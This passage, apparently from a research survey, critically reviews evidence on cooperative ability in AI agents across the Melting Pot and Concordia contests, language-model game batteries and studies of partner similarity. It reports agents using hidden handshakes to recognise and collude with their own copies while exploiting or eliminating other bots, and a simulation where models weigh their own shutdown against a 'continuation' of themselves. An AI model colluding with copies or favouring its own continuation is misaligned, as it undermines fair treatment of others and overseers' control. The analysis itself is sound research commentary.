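| Tic-tac-toe | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
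| Mini Hanabi | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games improve debating and cooperative games improve collaboration. But poker, in which one player wins what the other loses, improved collaboration exactly as much as the cooperative game Hanabi did. The differences also depend on very few answers. The Hanabi model's 2.4-point gain comes almost entirely from six more correct answers, three in a set of 30 competition problems and three in a set of 40.

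### Ruling out other skills

To show that cooperation itself carried over, an experiment has to rule out better perception, navigation and knowledge of the game. The most direct control is to train some agents alone in the same environments. Suppose that agents get these invented scores in new kitchens:

| Training | Cooking alone | Cooking with a new partner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Alone in many kitchens | 80 | 100 |
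| With a partner in many kitchens | 80 | 130 |

Training alone provides 100 of the 130 points that training with a partner seems to be worth, so only the other 30 require practice with a partner. Both kinds of agent score the same when cooking alone, which suggests that these 30 points don't come from being a better cook. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included a control trained alone, so nobody knows how much of their agents' success in new kitchens comes from cooperative ability. This control is limited in Forced Coordination, because an agent cannot practise the whole task alone. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) explains that the two cooks work in separate sections in this layout so that they have to cooperate.

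A scripted partner solves this problem because a researcher can decide exactly what it does. It might hand over every onion, always walk clockwise or stand still. An agent that behaves the same way with all these partners is not responding to them. Jha and colleagues came close to this test in Counter Circuit, where a CEC agent cooperated with both a self-play agent that walked clockwise and one that walked counterclockwise. Those two self-play agents struggled to work with each other. Zhang and colleagues found a state in Coordination Ring where their agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. If its partner was a beginner, it tended to use another pot so that at least one soup would get finished. These are the best signs in the Overcooked experiments that the agents adapt to their partners, but both are single examples.

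Hsing and colleagues also tested their trained agents when they could state a vote but not argue for it. With one trained agent per team, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%, which suggests that persuasion matters. With four, it fell from 98% to 50%. Four agents out of five can outvote the fifth, so an unpersuaded teammate cannot explain that drop. Preventing the trained agents from arguing may have changed their own votes.

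The remaining control is the one proposed earlier, a solo task in the same format. Ramesh et al. and Yuan et al. tested their models alone, but on exams and reading tasks that differ from the cooperative tests in many other ways. In a closer match for the guessing game, one model would choose all ten numbers, with the same feedback and number of rounds.

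## Contests with unseen scenarios

In most transfer experiments, the same researchers built the agents and chose the tests. A contest separates these jobs. The organisers hold back some scenarios, and the entrants submit agents without knowing whom those agents will meet. Two contests have done this with mixed-motive games. The Melting Pot contest of 2023 was open to any program that could play its four games, while the Concordia contest of 2024 was for agents built on a language model.

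### The Melting Pot contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe the four substrates:

- In Clean Up, seven players eat apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a river. Cleaning earns nothing.
- In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries. The most common colour ripens fastest, but players disagree about which colour is best.
- In Territory: Rooms, nine players earn points by claiming walls. They can also destroy walls and knock each other out of the game for good.
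- In an arena version of the prisoner's dilemma, eight players collect green tokens (cooperate) or red ones (defect), then play whoever they meet.

Each scenario mixes the agents under test, called focal agents, with bots that the organisers trained to behave in a particular way. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. In some public scenarios, focal agents joined groups that took turns cleaning. In others, free riders joined the focal agents, or the focal agents met bots that defected forever after one, two or three defections.

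An agent's best behaviour depends on its partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) illustrates this with two scenarios from a cooking game. In one, the agent joins three cooks who coordinate with each other, and it has to help without getting in their way. In the other, it joins three cooks who each try to do everything, so it should also work independently.

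In the contest's first phase, 73 teams tested agents on 22 public scenarios. In the second, 23 teams received scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and had ten days to adjust their agents. In the third, the organisers ran the chosen entries on all 51, so only 39 were completely new. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline in each phase.

The held-out scenarios changed only the co-players. Agapiou and colleagues designed Melting Pot on the assumption that agents already know the substrate. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses a harder split, training on five Melting Pot substrates and testing on a sixth. The contest also let each team submit different agents for different substrates, so a team's success in all four games may reflect its programmers' skill rather than a general ability in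 any one agent.

### How the winners played

The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game instead of training its agents, and refined the rules by watching how the agents performed. In Territory: Rooms, its agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots at the walls, which serves as a secret handshake like the one in the theory section. They treat any neighbour that does something else as an outsider and try to knock it out.

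In Clean Up, the winner's agents line up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners while the others only eat. One cleaner can stop once it has recently seen two other players in the water, and the other once it has recently seen three. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents prefer red tokens, so they defect by default.

The scoring rule rewarded such behaviour because it counted only the focal agents' average reward. Trivedi and colleagues had defined cooperative intelligence as reaching one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the ranking did not measure social welfare. They found that teams with high focal scores often left the bots with low scores, especially if the team used hand-written rules. In one game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory. In another, focal agents got reciprocating bots to clean the river,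 then ate apples for the rest of the game.

These agents did cooperate with their own copies. In resident mode most players are copies, so a resident score is partly a self-play score.

There is also good evidence that entrants tuned their agents to the contest. The top two teams excelled in a few substrates and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking teams separately by substrate would have prevented this, and that the final scenarios may have been more similar to the public ones than they expected. Comparing each entry's scores on the 12 practice scenarios with those on the other 39 would measure tuning directly.

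### Measurement layouts

An average over 51 scenarios does not show where an entry earned its points. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) investigated this for 26 entries from 12 teams, using measurement layouts, statistical models that explain an agent's scores by what each task demands. The organisers had labelled each scenario with 16 yes-or-no tags for the kinds of cooperation it required, and the model used seven: reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, prosocial newcomers and visitor (whether the agent is visiting).

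For each entry, the model estimates an ability θ_j for every tag *j* and a single base chance ρ. All of these are probabilities between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario is a product of seven numbers:

expected score = λ_1 · λ_2 · … · λ_7

Here λ_j equals θ_j if the scenario has tag *j*, and ρ otherwise. One very low ability therefore lowers the whole score, no matter how high the others are.

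The table gives some of the estimates for the winning team's best entry and for an entry from another team, Team 4.

| Estimate | Winner | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Visitor | 0.974 | 0.508 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.820 |
| Convention following | 0.570 | 0.700 |

Suppose a scenario requires reciprocity and convention following but has none of the other five tags. The winner's expected score is 0.416 × 0.570 × 0.837⁵, or 0.10. Team 4's is 0.820 × 0.700 × 0.811⁵, or 0.20. These scores are on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest results in the data. The same calculation for other scenarios gives:

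| Tags in the scenario | Winner | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Visitor | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Reciprocity and convention following | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The winner does better when the scenario has no tags or only the visitor tag, and Team 4 does better when the scenario requires reciprocity. The winner's rules could explain this. An agent that defects by default will do badly with bots that retaliate, while an agent that stops cleaning when others clean will do well as a visitor among altruists.

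Tešić and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. High-scoring entries had higher base chances, and some low-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. The researchers suggest that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. General competence may also have helped. For example, the winner's agents used a search algorithm to find the shortest path to their goals, which is useful whoever the other players are.

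Both findings are less informative than they seem because of how the model is structured. The base chance appears once for every absent tag, and many tags are rare, so it affects nearly every score several times. An entry with a high average will therefore almost always have a high base chance.

The abilities are also hard to compare between entries, because they mostly reflect how much an entry's score changes when a tag is present. An entry that scores equally badly in every scenario gets an ability about equal to its base chance. The eight lowest-scoring entries all have higher reciprocity estimates than the winner (0.48 to 0.74, against 0.42), but for a scenario that requires only reciprocity, the model predicts scores of 0.11 to 0.13 for them and 0.14 for the winner. Team 4's advantage is more convincing because its predicted score is also higher.

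If entries differed mainly in one general cooperative ability, those with high estimates for one ability should tend to have high estimates for the others. But among the other 18 entries, the visitor and reciprocity estimates correlate at about −0.9. This is evidence against a single ability, but it comes from only eight teams, and the winner's three entries contribute much of it. The model may also create part of the correlation, because when a scenario has both tags, a higher estimate for one ability requires a lower estimate for the other.

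The choice of tags is another weakness. Tešić and colleagues dropped three of the 16 because they applied to exactly the same scenarios as other tags. They dropped six more that did not correlate negatively with scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. That is sensible, but it means they chose the tags partly by using the scores that the tags were meant to explain. A tag can also correlate with high scores just because it is common in an easy game. The model leaves out the substrates, so a low reciprocity estimate may partly reflect weakness in one game. In an earlier analysis by Trivedi and colleagues, the winner did worst of the eight entries at the prisoner's dilemma.

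The tags predicted scores poorly for several entries. Tešić and colleagues interpreted only entries for which the model explained more than 25% of the variance in the test data. This test was fairly easy, because they averaged scores over blocks of five games and then divided the blocks into training and test data. The training data therefore probably included other games from almost every scenario in the test data.

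Trivedi and colleagues tested a measurement layout on scenarios left out of its training data. The layout used four tags and the four substrates. It predicted scores better than a constant did for seven of eight entries and tied with it for the eighth. But each round of testing used only about five scenarios per entry.

### The Concordia contest

The organisers' next contest used stories instead of coloured squares. Smith and colleagues ran it with five substrates, three of which were the fruit market, the strike and the village alliance described earlier. In the fourth, friends choose a pub, sometimes without knowing that one has closed. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show talk to each other and then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or a stag hunt.

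The final evaluation used the same five substrates in 14 held-out scenarios that changed the time, the place, the number of players and the co-players. Each agent also received a life story that its designers could not see in advance. Entrants therefore had to prepare for more variation than in Melting Pot, though they still knew what kinds of problems to expect.

Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. Their average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the theoretical minimum for each scenario, to 1, the theoretical maximum. In one scenario the average was close to 0.9. The maximum may depend on partners who refuse to do their part, so a score of 0.426 does not mean that agents achieved 43% of the cooperation open to them.

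The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 15 submissions finished ahead of the best baseline, a preset agent called the rational agent, which came 16th of 26 in the Elo ranking. Most of the 15 leads were small enough to be chance, and only five agents clearly outperformed the rational agent.

Before the contest began, Smith and colleagues also tagged each substrate with the abilities they thought it required, so the scores could not influence the tags. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

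These effects are hard to attribute to particular abilities because there are eight tags and only five substrates. In Smith and colleagues' list, persuasion applies to every substrate except haggling, so its apparent effect might only mean that agents find haggling easier. Convention following applies only to the reality show. Coordination, hidden information and social networks all apply only to the pub game, so low scores there could come from any of the three, or from something else about choosing pubs.

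Smith and colleagues also fitted measurement layouts to these results. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. This is consistent with a model with several cooperative abilities, but the problem with the tags applies here too. For some agents, all the prediction models did worse than guessing the agent's average score.

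### Do the rankings agree?

Elo can be unstable when differences are small, so Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents by four methods based on voting. Three methods (maximal lotteries, Copeland and ranked pairs) treat each task roughly like a voter who ranks the agents. The fourth, an experimental method, treats each run as a separate election. The table gives each finalist's position in the first round, out of 26, and its place in the final by Elo.

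| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Run by run | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 2 (tied) | 6 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Super agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 | 4 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 5 |

In the first round, all the methods rank Megamind first or second, counting ties, and put the rational agent in the middle. The rank of Cgcal, which went on to win, varies considerably between methods. In the final, all the methods Smith and colleagues applied give the same top three agents in the same order.

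Because the methods all process the same games, their agreement can show that a ranking does not depend on the formula, but not that it would hold with other scenarios or partners. The final was a better test of that because the leading agents now played with each other. Megamind fell from first by Elo in the first round to last in the final, which shows that a lead can depend on the other agents playing. Six agents are too few, however, to prove that the first round failed to measure a stable ability.

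### Lower scores in the evaluation

Several Concordia entrants reported that their agents scored much higher in the development phase than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a sign of overfitting, meaning the agents had adapted too closely to the public scenarios.

Luck can produce the same drop. Suppose an entrant tries 20 versions of an agent that are all equally good, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 0.05. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 0.09 above its true level, so its score will probably fall in the next test even if the new scenarios are no harder. Entrants made 878 submission attempts in total, which gave them many chances to select in this way. They also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted comparisons with earlier scores.

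Some entrants also tried to detect copies of their own agent, as the Melting Pot winner had done. An agent called Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. Another, Secret AIgent, had a mechanism for recognising clones. They came 23rd and 20th by Elo respectively, so the approach did not succeed as it had in Melting Pot. A likely reason is that a fixed signal is harder to send reliably in free-form conversation, especially through a small language model.

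### One model, many scaffolds

Every Concordia entry used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers limited how often an agent could call it. Entrants wrote only the scaffolds around it. Megamind's scaffold chose among several "expert" personalities, while Cgcal's looked for common ground with the others and still considered its own expected profit.

Using one model prevented richer teams from winning by buying a better one. It also means the ranking compares scaffolds and doesn't show which language models cooperate best. A scaffold that helps a small model may be useless or harmful to a stronger one. For example, reminding the agent of its goal will help a model that tends to forget it, but may only distract one that doesn't.

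The small model also limited what the contest could measure. Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant output, and entrants noticed agents saying one thing and then doing another. This could look like a broken promise when the model had only lost track of the conversation. Current models are far more capable than Gemma 2, so the average of 0.426 is a poor guide to how well language-model agents cooperate today.

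A survey of the entrants suggests that engineering mattered a lot. Twenty teams responded, and those that rated their programming skills higher tended to finish nearer the top (a correlation of −0.81 with final rank, where first place is rank 1). Knowledge of game theory had a correlation of +0.20 with final rank, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

The next contest used a wider range of games. According to NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge*, it tests the cooperative intelligence of language-model agents on several social-deduction and coordination tasks. It had tracks for generalization, and NeurIPS's *Efficient & Unlimited Generalization Track Winner* (2025) lists Ilya Makarov, who had also been on the Megamind team, as the speaker for the winning entry. Success in two contests is a small sign that something carries over between them, but what carries over may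 be the team's skill at building agents. Social-deduction games also reward spotting and telling lies, so a good overall result need not come from cooperation.

### Separating cooperation from skill at the game

Held-out scenarios make it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising how particular partners behave. An agent that scores well on them may still do so because it finds apples quickly, exploits generous bots or has a good scaffold. Neither contest's ranking separated these advantages from cooperative ability.

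Melting Pot already contains part of the solution, because the bots do nothing in two of its public Territory scenarios. An entry's score with idle bots shows roughly how well it plays when nobody responds, and comparing that with its score among active bots would show how much it gains or loses from dealing with others. Comparing the bots' rewards as well would show whether they also gained. For language-model agents, organisers could also run several models with each of several scaffolds to see whether the same models lead in new scenarios regardless of the code around them.

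## Language models across batteries of games

While the Concordia contest compared scaffolds, other researchers have kept the scaffold fixed and compared language models. If a language model has a general cooperative ability, its lead over other models should persist from game to game. Its scores will also depend on each game's rules and wording and on its partners. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show roughly how much each matters.

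### One rating for five games

Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, had eight models play 928 matches of five games, with two to five players each. In every round, the players first talk in pairs, then privately predict what the others will do, and finally all act at the same time. The games are:

- Coalition, in which players negotiate who joins a coalition and how its members divide the proceeds;
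- Scheduler, in which players rank the options differently but all do worst if they fail to agree on one;
- Tragedy of the Commons, in which players share a resource that lasts only if they show restraint;
- Survivor, in which players with limited ammunition try to be the last one standing;
- HUPI, in which players try to pick the highest number that nobody else picks.

Shoresh and colleagues gave each model a single Elo-style rating and used it to predict which of two models would score higher. The predictions had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.67. This is the probability that a model's predicted chance of winning was higher in a comparison it won than in one it lost, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect prediction yields 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest rating (1603) and Mistral Small the lowest (1420), which implies that GPT-5 should win 74% of their comparisons. Mistral Small outscored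 GPT-5 in about a quarter of them.

Adding separate adjustments for each game raised the AUC only to 0.69. Shoresh and colleagues also tried giving each model up to seven skills, whose importance could vary by game, but the AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.70. They concluded that one scale of social intelligence modestly distinguishes the models. The extra skills might have helped more in a larger study, since eight models and five games provide very little data for estimating them.

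A more direct check is whether the eight models' ratings correlate between individual games. The correlations between pairs of games range from 0.56 to 0.96 and average 0.70. GPT-5 came first in every game except Scheduler, where it was fourth. The true correlations may be lower, because Shoresh and colleagues estimated each game's rating as a departure from a shared one, which can make the ratings more similar. Still, models that did better than the others in one game clearly tended to do better in other games.

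It is much less clear that this tendency is a cooperative ability. Shoresh and colleagues did not control for the models' general capability, and the ratings look a lot like a ranking by capability. Two model families were tested in two sizes, and the larger model was rated higher in nine of the ten comparisons within a family and game. The differences between models were much smaller in matches without communication, which Shoresh and colleagues take as a sign that the games measure more than analytic skill. This is reasonable evidence that calculation alone does not explain the ratings. But a more capable model probably also writes more convincing messages, so removing the messages removes one way general capability could help.

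The outcome measure is also a problem, because a model wins a comparison by outscoring another model, whether or not the group earns more. A player who overfishes may outscore everyone else while ruining the fishery. Shoresh and colleagues partly correct for this by also comparing models that played the same game against the same opponents in separate matches. In that comparison, a model that lowers everyone's score, including its own, loses to one that doesn't. But the comparison still uses only each model's own score, and in Survivor and HUPI the players have little to gain jointly.

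### Consistent habits

Shoresh and colleagues also measured seven aspects of how each model played, including how accurately it predicted others, how predictable it was, how much its messages influenced others and how often it acted at others' expense. Another language model judged the aspects that are hard to count, such as influence and planning.

A model's profiles in different games correlated at 0.27 on average, while the profiles of different models in the same game correlated at −0.05. The second number is less informative than it looks, because if each profile records how a model differs from the average model, profiles of different models will correlate at about zero or slightly below however the models behave. The 0.27 is evidence that models are consistent in style across games, rather than in cooperative ability. A model that always makes aggressive demands has a very stable profile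 but may be a terrible partner.

Some habits also had different effects in different games. Acting at others' expense mattered in all five, but it raised a model's chances in some and lowered them in others. Shoresh and colleagues used the profiles to predict results for models left out of the fitting, and reached an AUC of 0.82 when each habit's weight could vary by game, compared with 0.75 when the weights were fixed. Influence and predictability were the best predictors of success, while planning and predicting others accurately mattered least. This ranking should be read cautiously because the judge rated influence from the same match whose result the rating was used to predict, and a player who gets its way will look influential. Being easily influenced was associated with lower scores, but giving way to others might well have been an advantage in a study that measured joint gains.

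### A c factor in groups of models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out the most direct search for a c factor in AI groups, in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*. They built 108 groups of three, five or eight agents from eight language models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Qwen2.5. Some groups used copies of one model, and others combined different models. Each agent answered a question alone, saw the answers of the agents it was linked to, and revised its answer once or twice. A vote then decided the group's answer, except on code and writing tasks, where the group submitted the answer most similar to the others.

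The groups did five tasks: answering general knowledge questions, solving mathematics problems, finding legal chess moves, programming, and writing sentences that include a given set of concepts. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.55, about twice as high as in human groups. The first factor accounted for 66.3% of the variance and the second for 18.7%. A factor computed from any four tasks predicted the fifth, with correlations above 0.8 for three tasks and around 0.5 for the other two.

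A single factor describes these results only roughly. Knowledge, mathematics and programming correlate at 0.85 or 0.86, but chess and writing correlate at only 0.09. If a single factor explained the correlations, the products compared in the four-task test described earlier would be equal, but here one is 0.85 × 0.09 = 0.08 and another is 0.51 × 0.53 = 0.27. Zhou and colleagues report a fit index of 0.967 out of 1 for the one-factor model, which is good, but a chi-squared test rejected an exact fit (p < 0.001).

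The factor seems to reflect mainly how good the models are. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ, groups of three copies of the same model ranged from 53 for GLM-4-9B to 117 for Qwen2.5-72B. Zhou and colleagues list every group's score, from which one can calculate that the choice of model accounts for 98% of the variance among the 32 groups of copies. These groups are less than a third of the sample but contribute about three quarters of its total variance. Bates and Gupta explain c in human groups as simply the members' intelligence, and that explanation fits these AI groups very well.

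Zhou and colleagues conclude instead that the most important predictor of a group's score was "skill congruence", the correlation between the agents' individual ability and their number of links. Skill congruence received more than 50% of the total importance, against 37% for average ability. But this correlation is undefined if all agents have the same number of links, as they do in 38 groups, including all the groups of copies. If Zhou and colleagues entered a fixed value such as zero for these groups, the variable would also have marked the groups of copies. The 20 lowest-scoring groups were all copies of one of the five weaker models, so that marker would predict scores well even if links had no effect.

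Better evidence that links matter comes from groups with the same members. Zhou and colleagues put five models in a star-shaped network, where one central agent exchanges answers with all the others, and varied which model was in the centre. After two rounds, the scores ranged from 87 to 108 and were highest when the strongest model was in the centre. The same five models scored 97 when every agent saw every answer. This effect of organisation is large but simple, since a strong model in the centre can pass its answers to all the others.

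These tasks also don't require cooperation, because a single model can do all of them alone. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) uses a stricter test, the equal-computation comparison suggested earlier. It allows a group and the same agents working separately the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). When every agent sees the whole task, extra agents contribute only more attempts, and a group cannot outperform someone who always picks the best of several independent answers. Zhou and colleagues' factor ranks groups against each other, so a group could score 120 and still gain nothing from its members' interaction.

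Zhou and colleagues also used features such as size, links and average ability to predict more than 80% of the variance in the scores of groups left out of the fitting. But each arrangement of models appears twice in the sample, once with two rounds and once with three, usually with almost the same score. Unless they kept these pairs together when dividing the sample, many of the "new" groups were nearly identical to ones in the training data, which made their scores easier to predict. The factor did have some practical use, since two programs that search for good networks improved by 4.6% on average on unseen tasks when they also optimized for a high predicted score on it.

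### Rules that make cooperation pay

A model's results can depend heavily on the rules of the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, paired in every combination, on the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players does best by naming a price slightly below the other's. When the games lasted a single round, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

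These results reveal little about the models' disposition, because Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points. Defecting was the right way to follow that instruction. They then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
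- With reputation, players get new partners each round but see what those partners did recently.
- With mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. For example, it might cooperate only if all players use it.
- With contracts, players can agree on binding payments that depend on what each of them does.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that the cooperative outcome can be an equilibrium under mediation and contracts. The same is true of repetition and a version of reputation with longer records, if future rounds are likely enough. Success therefore depends on whether the agents can find and keep to a cooperative arrangement, so the results come closer to measuring cooperative ability. The table gives each model's average payoff, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate. The reputation column is for the version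 that shows only a partner's own record.

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
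| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The mechanism matters more than the model in most of the table. A change from no mechanism to contracts raises the average by 0.73, while the best and worst models under repetition differ by only 0.15. (Payoffs above 1 are possible because a contract can transfer points from one player to another.)

The models rank similarly in some columns but not in others. Payoffs under repetition, mediation and contracts correlate with one another at 0.66 to 0.95, partly because GPT-4o does worst in all three. Payoffs under reputation correlate negatively with each of the others. With six models, and margins of error of around 0.15 in the reputation column, the negative correlations could be due to chance. They may also arise because a model that defects on trusting strangers will earn more than the strangers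 do.

GPT-4o's results show that willingness to cooperate is different from the ability to do so. It was the only model that often cooperated in single-round dilemmas, yet it regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium in the stag hunt, where cooperating requires no sacrifice. GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty in the stag hunt, although it almost always defected in the dilemmas.

Other behaviour under reputation is hard to explain by any consistent strategy. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, although a shorter future makes a good reputation less valuable. A higher payoff in this setting is therefore weak evidence of skill at handling reputations.

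Rankings in the same game also depended on who else was playing. Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which models that earn more become more common. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second-best of the six models but finished second-worst once the population had changed. Cooperation became almost universal when games were repeated or included mediation or contracts.

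Other batteries gave similar results. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation differed between providers and between generations of models. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) found no uniform tendency to cooperate in its six games.

### The same game in different words

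A game's wording can matter as much as its rules. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the text of a prisoner's dilemma. When the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated nearly 100% of the time, whatever the payoffs. When they were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two, so the larger models' apparent willingness to cooperate was mostly a reaction to the move's name.

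Even multiplying all payoffs by the same number, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, can affect how often models cooperate. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the average cooperation rate of five models varied by 15 percentage points over ten payoff scales. The size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the goal somewhat differently, so the language itself may not be responsible.

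Wording effects matter most to the case for a general ability or disposition when they change how models rank. A new label that made every model 20 points more cooperative would leave the ranking intact. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) suggests that rewording would often change the ranking. It gave models two social dilemmas with a choice already filled in and measured how strongly this default attracted each model. Wording the default as an instruction strengthened the attraction, while wording it as a permission weakened it. The wording mattered more than the model, and a trivial rephrasing could change the same model's reaction from weak to strong. A single prompt is therefore not enough to label a model as cooperative or uncooperative. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) accordingly varied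 both the framing of a prisoner's dilemma and the form in which players saw its history.

Some evidence also suggests that models' profiles are stable. Shoresh and colleagues gave each game two background stories, so that Survivor was a fight between cowboys in some matches and between pirates in others. A model's profiles under the two stories correlated at 0.39 within the same game and number of players, but at 0.80 when averaged over all games. We would expect this pattern if the profiles reflected a lasting trait and single measurements were noisy. But turning cowboys into pirates is a mild change, since neither word implies a particular move, whereas "Cooperate" may work almost like an instruction. As before, the profiles describe habits rather than success at cooperating.

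*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that when some modern models learn how similar their partner is to them, they react consistently across cooperation problems, payoffs and framings. It also found that models differ drastically from each other. If only some models are this consistent, a general score could be meaningful for them even if it means little for the rest.

### The partner

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested whether similar models cooperate better, using all 276 possible pairs of 23 open-weight models, including each model paired with a copy of itself. To measure similarity without having the models interact, they gave every model the same texts and compared the patterns of internal activity in each pair. Similarity scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.92.

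The pairs played four games. In the first, one player gives a one-word hint and the other guesses a secret word. The second is a public goods game. In the third, the players divide a dollar and get nothing if they demand more than that in total. In the fourth, each tries to guess two thirds of the average of their numbers. Potter and colleagues then fitted the equation

Y_ij = α + β · similarity_ij + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

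where Y_ij is the result when models *i* and *j* play together. The terms u_i and v_j allow some models to do better than others with all partners, so β shows what similarity adds.

The most similar pairs guessed 66% more words correctly than the least similar pairs. Based on the reported slopes, the corresponding difference is roughly 27% in the public goods game, 24% in dividing a dollar and 4% in the number game. The effect remained after Potter and colleagues controlled for the difference between the two models' scores on a general knowledge test, so it does not simply reflect mismatched capability.

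The effect of similarity may still be small in most practical cases. When Potter and colleagues also controlled for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, split text into tokens in the same way or differed in size, going from the lowest to the highest similarity was associated with an improvement of only 0.06 standard deviations. That figure combines the four games, and if the researchers standardised all the results together, differences between games would have increased the standard deviation and made the effect look smaller. Similarity mattered most in the networks' earliest layers, which suggests that similar models associate words in similar ways. This would help a lot with guessing words but much less with trust.

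The finding supports the earlier caution about self-play scores, since a model's most similar partner is its own copy. If there were a general cooperative ability, the same models would have high values of u_i and v_j in the equation across all four games. Potter and colleagues used these terms to isolate the effect of similarity, but the same design could test whether models keep their advantage from game to game.

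Knowing who the partner is can change cooperation even if the partner stays the same. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families played cooperative games. When agents could see each other's family, they preferred to interact with their own, although nothing in the task rewarded this. The success rate in purely cooperative tasks fell from 96% to 81%, and groups needed 55% more tokens to reach a decision. Visible labels can therefore harm a mixed group even though real similarity can help a pair. In the repeated public goods game of *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), telling a model that it was playing with itself increased cooperation in some conditions and reduced it in others.

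Models may also treat people and other agents differently. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) measured how much attention small models paid to their relationship with a user and how much they cooperated with other agents in a trust game. The correlation between the two was −0.12, but only four models were tested, so the true correlation could be almost anything. The result is at most a hint that friendliness towards users does not carry over to games.

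Perrault and Wilder examined the partner's identity more closely, in a simulation where models earn credits to pay their own running costs and shut down if they run out. The models chose between options that gave different amounts to themselves and to a partner. The researchers described the partner as a continuation of the model, a "fork" of it, a model with similar goals, or a different model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for its partner as much as one for itself if the partner was a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and less if it was a different model. It was often willing to shut down so that a continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did this for a fork, even though the two descriptions differed only in the words "continuation" and "fork".

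Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, valued other models' credits as much as its own with nearly every partner, and often let itself shut down to keep its partner running. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let that partner shut down. Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 became more generous when told that future partners would see their choices, but Fable changed little. This suggests that Fable's generosity depended less than theirs on expecting something in return.

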